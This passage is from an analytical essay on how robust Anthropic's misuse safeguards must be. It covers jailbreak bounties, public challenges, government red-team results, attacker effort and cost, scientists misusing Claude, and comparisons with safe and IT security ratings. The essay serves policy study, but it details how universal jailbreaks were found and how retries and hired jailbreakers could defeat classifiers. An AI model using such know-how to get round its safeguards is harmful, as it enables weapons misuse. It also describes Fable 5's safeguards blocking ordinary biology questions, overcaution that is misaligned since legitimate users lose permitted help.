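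The policy gives some support for counting this kind of help. In the rules for testing a model's capabilities, Anthropic listed "expert prompting" among the resources that "a realistic attacker would have access to". The red-teaming criterion similarly refers to threat actors with "realistic access levels and resources". "Expert prompting" may mean only skill at getting good work out of a model, not skill at defeating its safeguards. Even so, it would be odd to test a model's capabilities on the assumption that attackers have expert help, but test its safeguards on the assumption that they have none.

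Anthropic has tested whether novices can misuse a guarded model by borrowing an expert's jailbreak. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. The first group had only internet search, and the second had a helpful-only model (one without safeguards). The third had a guarded model and a tool that applied the expert's jailbreak whenever the model refused. The third group did no better than the first, even though technical problems had led Anthropic to give it an extra day. The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than both.

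This is good evidence that a novice can gain little from a borrowed jailbreak. But Anthropic tested only one jailbreak, with eight people. It concluded that this jailbreak badly degraded the model's answers and warned against assuming that others would do the same. The participants also couldn't change the jailbreak they were given, whereas an attacker with a skilled accomplice could ask for a better one.

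That difference could matter a great deal, because universal jailbreaks don't always work on new questions without changes. In the public challenge, even people who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. A buyer who cannot adapt the method may therefore get stuck at the first new question. Groups that include a jailbreaker are a greater concern than individuals who buy a jailbreak once.

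A further trial suggests how much a lone novice might gain if the safeguards failed completely. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

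With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI access also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Models newer than those tested may help more.

Still, the result complicates the threshold's description of the attacker. Participants worked alone, without human guidance, and most failed whether or not they could use a model. If lone beginners mainly lack practical skill, a jailbreak may be more useful to people with laboratory experience, who are fewer but may lack only knowledge.

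### Are states and trained scientists included?

Anthropic's deployment text does not list which attackers the safeguards must stop. The neighbouring Security Standard does include a list of attackers, and it excludes state programmes that specifically target the company.

Anthropic wrote exclusions where it wanted them, so one could argue that it deliberately left them out here and that the text covers everyone. However, the policy's table mentions only "non-state adversaries". When Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard in May 2025, it also explained that the threat it had in mind was large numbers of people using unguarded models, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. This suggests that Anthropic had large numbers of novices in mind when it considered misuse.

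Anthropic excluded states from the Security Standard because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The same reasoning applies to misuse, because blocking a state weapons programme's questions achieves little if the model cannot help the programme. But this reasoning holds only for models that are too weak to help. It fails at the higher threshold, CBRN-4, which Anthropic defined as the ability to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

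A trained scientist working without state support falls between the two thresholds, because this person has far more than a basic technical background but is not a team or a government programme. The deployment standard does not exclude this attacker, and terrorist organisations, which are on the Security Standard's list, can recruit graduates. The only restriction comes from the red-teaming criterion, which requires that the information "greatly increases" the attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. A weak model adds little to what an expert already knows, so its safeguards do not have to stop experts, but a strong model's might.

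On this reading, the safeguards must stop more kinds of attackers as models improve, even if the standard's wording stays the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes roughly this development. The company wrote that evaluations clearly showed its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it aimed its safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It could no longer give that assurance for its 2026 models.

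### The scientists in the September 2026 cases

That threat intelligence report, published in September 2026, also describes five biological cases from Anthropic's platform. Unlike the novice described in the threshold, all the users were working scientists, and several had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Who used Claude, and for what | How long they persisted | Models | What the safeguards did |
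|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers seeking a grant to enhance a mosquito-borne virus at a military institute, through a platform serving dozens of life scientists | The platform's operator returned within days of the bans, and the research continued | Not named | Blocked all the grant requests, though Claude later gave editorial help with the research |
| A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
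| A reseller's customer seeking a grant for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory | About an hour | Opus 5 | Did not block the application |
| A state-supported researcher designing molecules based on venoms | Not stated | Not named | Let most of the work through, by design |
| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Not stated, but wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude | Not named | Let most of the work through, by design |

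None of the five cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic banned accounts, but in three of the cases the classifiers let most or all of the work through. The CBS News article *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) nevertheless summarised the report as showing that Anthropic had blocked the scientists.

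The cases do not show that Anthropic broke its promise of robustness. Four of them came to light or ended in bans in May 2026, three months after Anthropic replaced the phrase. The classifiers also worked in the situations Anthropic designed them for. The bird flu researcher had to use older models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis, study design and planning. The venom and toxin projects went ahead because Anthropic built the classifiers to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

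The cases do show how capable users behave. The platform's operator lost access and came back within days, able to pass refused questions to more permissive models from other companies. This is a clear example of a persistent attempt, but it depended much more on money, helpers and access than on clever prompts. The poxvirus application took only an hour. Anthropic had based its 2025 safeguards on attackers who need help for weeks or months, and an expert who knows exactly what to ask for may need much less. But writing a grant application is very different from building a weapon, so this case is weak evidence of how long a real weapons project would rely on a model.

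Anthropic could not determine the work's ultimate purpose and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm. It noted that they might not know the purpose themselves. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

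Outside experts were even more cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to determine whether the research had any relationship to a state weapons programme. He pointed out that all the pathogens were existing public health threats and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge the research's purpose, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and whether the country had an active weapons programme.

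The scientists tried to hide who and where they were. Koblentz said secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but thought these people might simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, found the cases compatible with legitimate researchers getting around a geographical ban to get the help that American and European colleagues already have. This plausibly explains most of the conduct, because Anthropic does not offer its service where these users were, and an honest scientist there would have to hide too. It explains less well why one researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

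### The cost of stopping experts

If a user's purpose is unclear even after an investigation, a classifier with access only to the conversation is unlikely to identify it. Suppose 10,000 biologists and five weapons scientists ask the same questions about a virus. The classifier would treat both groups the same way, so a developer that wants to stop the weapons scientists has to refuse the biologists too, or find another way to tell them apart.

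Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a query, the system passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user. The company said it was worried about sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and about states that probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes.

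This is a much broader set of attackers than in May 2025, and the safeguards against them disrupted other users more. The first ASL-3 classifiers covered a narrow range of information, and Anthropic expected false alarms to affect only a small part of its traffic. Fable 5's classifiers reacted to questions about symptoms and school biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had known the restrictions would frustrate legitimate users. It defended them because the alternative was delaying the whole model by weeks or months, and because misuse could be catastrophic.

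In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained it. In the company's tests, the system passed about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Patients, students and clinicians should benefit most, as they can now ask about lab results or how a disease works. Allowing these questions probably helps any kind of attacker very little, so the original block added little safety for the inconvenience it caused. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for dangerous requests that the new version misses, writing only that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content.

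Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This remaining block shows that Anthropic had decided to stop researchers as well as novices. Safeguards aimed only at novices would not need to cover so much professional science, and the earlier classifiers had let the venom and toxin projects through. Legitimate researchers therefore lose the model's help because Anthropic chose to guard against other researchers. The loss could be serious, since Anthropic's own example of useful dual-use work is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

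The block also slows experts down more than it stops them. Questions that Fable 5 will not answer go to Opus 5, the model that drafted the entire poxvirus application in about an hour. Anthropic justifies this by saying that Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to limit how much an attacker gains, but it would not satisfy someone who expected the safeguards to keep attackers out.

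Anthropic made this trade-off itself. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for catching and publishing the five cases. But Gounder also quoted his warning that these efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires developers to evaluate their models for such risks.

Anthropic concluded from the cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Checking identities should help with novices who pose as scientists, but it will help less with users like those in the five cases, who were scientists, because Anthropic would also have to judge what their institutions wanted the research for.

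## How much effort must the safeguards withstand?

"Persistent attempts to misuse" could mean repeated attacks on the safeguards or sustained use of the model for a long project. Anthropic's September 2026 cases include both. The operator of the life sciences platform kept attacking the safeguards, returning within days of each ban. The bird flu researcher used the model for a long project, sending thousands of messages over several weeks.

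An attacker may spend much more or less time getting a jailbreak than using it. Someone could copy a jailbreak in an afternoon and use it for six months, or search for six months to get a single answer. Anthropic's threat model is about long use, but it reports almost all its test results in hours spent attacking.

A tester who makes one strategy work on eight varied questions has found a universal jailbreak, which a long project would need, even though the tester has not run one.

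### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

In the first large trial, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, among them academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. Over two months, the participants tried to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten CBRN questions, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if an automatic grader found in it at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give.

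Participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is conservative. The central estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated this estimate against self-reported hours, which may inflate it. But these figures are totals for the whole group. About 183 of the invited people were active, so the central estimate works out at roughly 26 hours each. Some people presumably did far more, but the trial is still poor evidence of what one person could do in 200 hours.

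The system also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. A model that refuses everything can withstand any number of hours of attack, so the number of hours means little without the refusal rate.

One report seemed to succeed. Anthropic traced it to a bug that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count it as a classifier failure. That choice is reasonable in a study of classifiers but makes less sense under the policy, whose remediation criterion also covers bugs.

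The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a jailbreak for some of the questions would already show worrying gaps. Participants found such partial jailbreaks, and Anthropic paid out most of the $95,000 in rewards for them. Sharma and colleagues thought many of the best-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested, because participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. They also acknowledged that participants might have found stronger attacks with better incentives, since the rules rewarded them as soon as they reached half the detail.

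### A public challenge that lasted a week

Anthropic's public challenge followed in February 2025 and ran for seven days. On the challenge's web page, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic estimated the total effort at 3,700 hours, over more than 300,000 chats. Of the 339 people who passed the first question, four answered all eight, finishing on the sixth and seventh days. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and their average was 50.

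Anthropic judged that only one of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline and decided that the remaining two did not qualify. The 50-hour average is therefore the time taken to get eight answers by any means, and a single reusable method may well take longer to find.

On the other hand, the challenge closed just as people were starting to succeed. If the 339 participants account for all the hours, they averaged about 11 each, far less than any of the four who finished. Nobody knows how many of the others would have finished with another week, which someone spending months on a weapon would have.

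The automatic grader made the test easier than a real attack, and so did Anthropic's decision to leave the classifiers unchanged throughout. In deployment, Anthropic could fix weaknesses as it found them and investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers. A real attacker might therefore need more than 50 hours, or might get caught first.

The public result is consistent with the invited trial, because the public trial used fewer and different questions, and the invited participants faced the prototype that refused nearly half of all requests. Together, the trials suggest that in early 2025 almost no one could find a universal jailbreak in a day or two, but a few skilled people could if they kept trying for a week.

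### Did the results carry over to the deployed system?

Anthropic gave several reasons why the earlier test results might not apply to the classifiers it planned to deploy with Claude Opus 4. Those classifiers were smaller than the ones people had attacked, and Anthropic wanted them to refuse fewer harmless requests. The public challenge dealt with chemical weapons, not biological ones. Difficulty also depends on the question. In the invited trial, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four contained answers to the hardest. Classifier guards were also still uncommon, and Anthropic expected jailbreakers to adapt to them.

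To check the release candidate, Anthropic replayed attacks that had worked in earlier bug bounty testing. The new system blocked 98.3 per cent of them, compared with 93.1 per cent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. This is decent evidence that the new system's smaller classifiers were no worse against known attacks. It is weak evidence of how they would hold up against attackers who adapt to them, because people had designed the replayed attacks for a different system.

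Jailbreakers did adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported further tests of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers and of three successors. All the tests used eight CBRN questions, with maximum rewards ranging from $25,000 to $35,000. Participants found four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. This figure is only roughly comparable with the earlier 50 hours, because the classifiers and the way of counting hours both differed, but it gives no sign that the work was getting harder.

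In the successors, an exchange classifier evaluates the model's answer together with the user's question, while the older system evaluated them separately. The two-stage system adds a first check that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the production system, the first check monitors the model's internal activity.

| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Time to discovery |
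|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal jailbreaks |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the vulnerabilities |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the vulnerability |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight.

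The production system has the best record. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and the system refused only 0.05 per cent of traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic described it as substantially more robust in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, and wrote that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak.

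Finding no universal jailbreaks in the production system is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that system also received the fewest attempts. Red-teamers found four in 695,000 queries against the previous generation. If they found them at a constant rate per query, a system no better than the old one would yield about 1.1 in 198,000 queries, with roughly a one in three chance of yielding none. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is a little more informative. At the old rate, the expected count is 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none is about 12 per cent. The new system is probably better, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

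The bounty for the two-stage system also turned up no universal jailbreak, even though bounty hunters sent it 569,000 queries, nearly three times as many as the production system received. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote and left it out of the general summary. If a clean bounty result was misleading for the two-stage system, it is hard to put much weight on one for the production system.

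### What government testers managed

Of the testers whose results are public, the most skilled work for governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after deployment. These included universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

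Anthropic gave these testers help that no ordinary attacker has: unguarded versions of the models to practise on, documents about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. Their success shows that the jailbreaks existed, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic missed the standard, because the red-teaming criterion covers only attackers with realistic access. Anthropic did not publish how many hours the testers spent on this work.

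The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on each. They needed 10 minutes on the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public. On the later model they needed over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute expected that a novice would need far longer.

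Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gave jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found that some recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that more capable models were not noticeably harder to break. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into its defences. The 40-fold increase compares two particular models, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a trend.

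The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. If the standard means that no expert can ever find one, none of those systems has met it.

Figures from 2026 mostly concern hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reported about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. These results don't carry over to biological weapons, where developers usually apply stronger safeguards.

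The public evidence on Anthropic's newest models doesn't include a figure for how much effort their safeguards can withstand. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published in summer 2026, that the American centre had tested both the old and new cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders can't compare this finding with the earlier tests without knowing how many hours the testers spent, what access they had and what counted as success. As of late November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had no newer blog post on how long biological jailbreaks take.

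Seven hours is one working day. The institute's red-teamers are much more skilled than most attackers, so a seven-hour result for them may be acceptable if the standard covers only people far less skilled. But if a realistic attacker can have or hire comparable skill, safeguards that last a day are not robust to persistent attempts in any ordinary sense of "persistent".

### What does $520 an hour measure?

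Effort can also be expressed in money. In May 2025 Anthropic calculated that if a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, its top bounty of $26,000 pays $520 an hour. By February 2026 the maximum had risen to $45,000, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). At the same rate, $45,000 would pay for about 87 hours.

The 87 hours is how long a bounty hunter could work before the pay fell below the earlier rate, not a measurement of how long the safeguards hold out. If Anthropic doubled the bounty, that figure would double, but the model would be no harder to break. The $45,000 bounty pays about $1,670 an hour if a jailbreak takes 27 hours, the average for the previous generation of classifiers, and $450 an hour if it takes 100.

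The calculation also leaves out people who fail, since only those who succeed earn $520 an hour. In the public challenge, Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour. In the invited trial, it paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. Many participants were there for the challenge or the publicity, so these are not normal wages. But someone deciding whether to spend a month on the bounty would care more about the average return than about the winner's.

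Failed attempts can cost attackers money too. If the public challenge is typical, a group that hired people at random and paid them by the hour would pay for about 925 hours of work, or $481,000 at the $520 hourly rate, for each participant who answered all eight questions. A group that pays only on success, as Anthropic does, avoids that cost if it can find skilled people willing to take the risk. It would then have to offer more than $45,000, plus whatever a jailbreaker would want for helping to build a weapon. That expense is a serious barrier for a lone student but much less of one for a funded group.

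Measuring effort in hours also leaves out how many people are working at once. If 100 people each try for ten hours, they put in 1,000 hours in less than two days, and one of them may succeed even though nobody worked for long. Defenders can also use many people at once. Since May 2025, Anthropic has averaged more than 100 active bounty hunters a month, who may find a method before an attacker does. But they have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and work on eight set biology questions. Outside attackers have no such limits on what they try, and whatever they find stays secret.

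Human hours stop being a good measure of effort when the search for jailbreaks is automated. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years. Such a search might take only a few weeks of staff time, so a test reported only in human hours would greatly understate the effort. Total cost is probably the fair comparison, and an attacker with little money could not match what OpenAI spent.

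The biggest omission is reuse. Suppose someone spends 50 hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people then use it. The effort comes to three minutes per user, and the $26,000 comes to $26. This applies only if the developer either doesn't learn of the method or is slow to fix it, and if the method works for people who can't adapt it. Under those conditions, the hours needed to find a jailbreak barely indicate how hard misuse is for the next person.

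### Retries over a long project

None of these figures measures whether an attacker could keep getting help for months. Asking eight questions instead of one tests whether a method is reusable, but eight is far fewer than the dozens of queries an attacker might spread over a project. Anthropic's trial of a borrowed jailbreak covered continued use, but not the effort of finding a jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of persistence with a simple model. They treated a weapons project as a chain of steps, each of which needs an answer. They gave the attacker a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40 per cent chance of a partial one, based on their most successful participant. Over ten steps, the chance of a detailed answer every time is about 0.6 per cent (0.6¹⁰). They concluded that safeguards could cut the AI's help on long projects by several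 orders of magnitude, though they stressed that the calculation was only illustrative.

The calculation assumes one try per step, but a persistent attacker would try again. With three independent tries per step, the chance of getting at least one detailed answer at a given step rises from 60 to about 94 per cent, and the chance of getting through all ten steps rises from 0.6 to about 52 per cent. The 52 per cent figure is too high because real retries are not independent: a question that is hard to jailbreak once tends to stay hard. But how much safeguards hinder a long project still depends on how many retries the attacker gets.

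Retrying also takes time. The last question in the public challenge took at least three hours. If every new question took three hours, an attacker who had eight answers and needed 40 would need another 96 hours, on top of the original 50. Each failed attempt would also increase the chance that a classifier flags the account.

Flagging a jailbreak attempt helps only if someone acts on the flag. Bounty hunters are there to test the classifiers and can trigger them as often as they like, so their results don't show how many tries an ordinary account would get. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use slower, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks in past conversations. By February 2026, it had given this monitoring less emphasis because it had not found the results actionable enough to prioritise.

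## How do other security standards specify skill, time and equipment?

A result such as "50 hours" means little without knowing who was attacking, what resources they had and how many hours would have been enough to pass. Anthropic's policy specifies none of this. Standards for safes and IT products, and RAND's security levels for AI model weights, specify much of it in advance.

### Safes: minutes, tools and the size of the hole

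The current edition of the US standard UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (Underwriters Laboratories, 2011; reaffirmed 2020), sorts safes into classes named after the attack they withstand. A TL-15 safe resists tools on its door and front face for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe resists them for 30. "X6" means testers may attack all six sides, "TR" adds torches and "TX" adds explosives. A safe in the most demanding class that UL (2009) listed, TXTL-60X6, resists tools, torches and explosives on all six sides for an hour.

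According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a TL-30 safe fails its test only if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, so a badly damaged safe with a smaller hole still passes.

The minutes are "net working time", which means the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. A TL-30 rating therefore means that well-prepared people failed to get in with 30 minutes of actual cutting and drilling, and most burglars would presumably take longer.

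Anthropic has published no test that combines this preparation with a count of hours. Its government testers had similar help, but their hours are not public. The bounty hunters whose hours Cunningham and colleagues reported had only ordinary programming access to the guarded model. Net working time would also be a poor measure for jailbreaks, because much of the work is thinking about what to try next.

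UL's testers measure how long a safe resists attack, but others decide whether that is long enough. For example, the manufacturer American Security notes in *A TL Rated Safe Guide* that insurers may require a TL-listed safe for certain levels of coverage. Anthropic judged both how well its own safeguards resist attack and whether that is enough.

### IT products: points for the effort an attack takes

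The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), new evaluations have had to use the 2022 edition since July 2024, except for one type, which may use the previous edition until the end of 2026.

Evaluators using Common Criteria's manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), score an attack on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Window of opportunity covers how much access the attacker needs and whether anyone might notice the attack. The sum of the points is the attack potential, a measure of how much the attack demands of the attacker.

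A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. The developer chooses in advance which band the product will resist, and the product fails if an attack in that band or a lower one succeeds. Evaluators report any harder attacks they know of as "residual vulnerabilities", and the product can still pass.

The points table has no row for persistence. The nearest idea is motivation, which the manual discusses at length but does not score. According to the manual, except in extreme cases, it is hard to work out the probability of an attack from the attackers' motivation. But motivation does suggest how much expertise and how many resources attackers will commit, and evaluators can score those. Anthropic's word "persistent" similarly needs to be translated into days, skills and money before anyone can test against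 it.

### Scoring the 50-hour red-teamer

In Anthropic's public challenge, the four participants who answered all eight questions took 50 hours on average. The table shows the scores for such an attack under the challenge's conditions.

| Factor | Possible points | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | The work fits into one week, as it did in the seven-day challenge |
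| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | A skilled red-teamer who devises new attacks is an expert, and a team of two in the same field scores no higher |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely held secrets) | 0 | Participants knew only what Anthropic had published |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | Anthropic had invited the attacks, so detection carried no risk |
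| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of bespoke equipment) | 0 | An ordinary computer was enough, and the grader that Anthropic supplied costs no points |
| **Total** | | **7** | **Basic** |

Seven points is in the lowest band, so a product defeated by this attack would fail at every level of resistance a developer can claim. Under the manual, evaluators assume the worst case for time, which here is the fastest participant's time, but this doesn't change the score because 33 hours also scores 1.

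This score applies only to the challenge, which was easier than a real attack. An attacker using an ordinary account would risk detection and would need access for more than a day but less than a month. This scores 4 points for window of opportunity and raises the total to 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. Without the grader, the attacker might also need a chemist to judge the answers. Experts in two distinct fields score 8 instead of 6, which would raise the total to 13, still Enhanced-Basic. If the attacker also had to build a substitute for the grader and evaluators counted it as specialised equipment, the total would be 17, which is Moderate.

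The same 50 hours can therefore fall into any of three bands under reasonable assumptions. The drafters warned that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The score is most useful for showing how much the result depends on conditions that "robust to persistent attempts" doesn't specify.

The table is also too coarse to capture the differences that matter in jailbreaking. The UK AI Security Institute took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and over seven hours for a later one, but both times score 0 because they are under a day. Only the expertise score would reflect the improvement, since the earlier attack used a weakness that was already public. Similarly, in one of the manual's examples, a layman guesses a numerical passcode in 42 hours on average, and the attack scores one point.

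A larger problem is deciding what counts as the attack. Elapsed time includes the time needed to "sustain effort required to mount the attack", which could cover months of using a jailbreak for a weapons project. If the project takes three months, elapsed time scores 10. Window of opportunity scores another 10, because the attacker needs access for at least a month, and expertise scores 6. The total is 26, which is rated Beyond High, although the jailbreak is no harder to find.

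A standard for AI safeguards should measure the time needed to defeat them separately from the time spent using the model afterwards. Three months in which the model was helping the attacker should not count toward the safeguards' strength. Long use should count only to the extent that someone is watching for it and can cut it off.

### Model weights: defining the attacker first

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels, each defined by the class of attacker that a system can probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the same five classes for protecting AI companies' research ideas.

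| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
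| 4 | 100 people from relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The definitions also cover access and infrastructure. The outside attackers in the first three classes, for example, start with no access to the organisation.

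RAND observed that general cybersecurity frameworks had been moving from fixed levels to requirements that each organisation defines for itself. This makes it easier to fit security to an organisation's needs, but it can also lead to "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough. RAND considered that reasonable where a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem where its security affects society more widely. In October 2024, Anthropic also made its misuse standard less prescriptive, though the risk that standard addresses is a catastrophe for other people.

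RAND's levels concern the theft of model weights, and RAND explicitly left the misuse of legitimate access out of scope, so the levels do not apply directly to jailbreaks. RAND also described its lists of security measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its descriptions of attackers are still useful for jailbreaks if a developer replaces hacking skill with skill in jailbreaking and weapons science.

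On that basis, the 50-hour red-teamer is well within class 2, which allows one capable person several weeks. Defending against the terrorist organisations in class 3, which Anthropic's Security Standard also covers, is much more demanding. Ten people working 40 hours a week for three months would put in about 5,200 hours (520 each), more than all the participants in the public challenge combined.

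RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, not the chance across all attackers. Anthropic did not make clear which of the two it meant. A misuse standard that adopted the attacker classes would still need to specify how many such attackers it expects.

### Copies, updates and silent failures

A jailbreak can spread to thousands of people who did none of the work of finding it, whereas a burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe must do the work again on the next. The Common Criteria partly account for such reuse, because evaluators assume that whoever finds a weakness can write a step-by-step script for attacking other copies of the product. If someone published a jailbreak that worked without changes, the attack in the worked example would fall from 7 points to 0, since any layman could carry it out within a day. A rating for AI safeguards would therefore have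 to lapse once a working jailbreak is in circulation, even if the model has not changed.

Certification also assumes that the product stays the same. Common Criteria evaluators must check that the version they test matches the one the developer wants certified. The process makes some allowance for new attacks. For example, the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) recommends a new search of public vulnerability databases if the last one is at least 30 days old when the evaluators finish their report. But Anthropic estimated in May 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers to fix a weakness in one to ten days, so a certificate for them could be out of date before it was signed.

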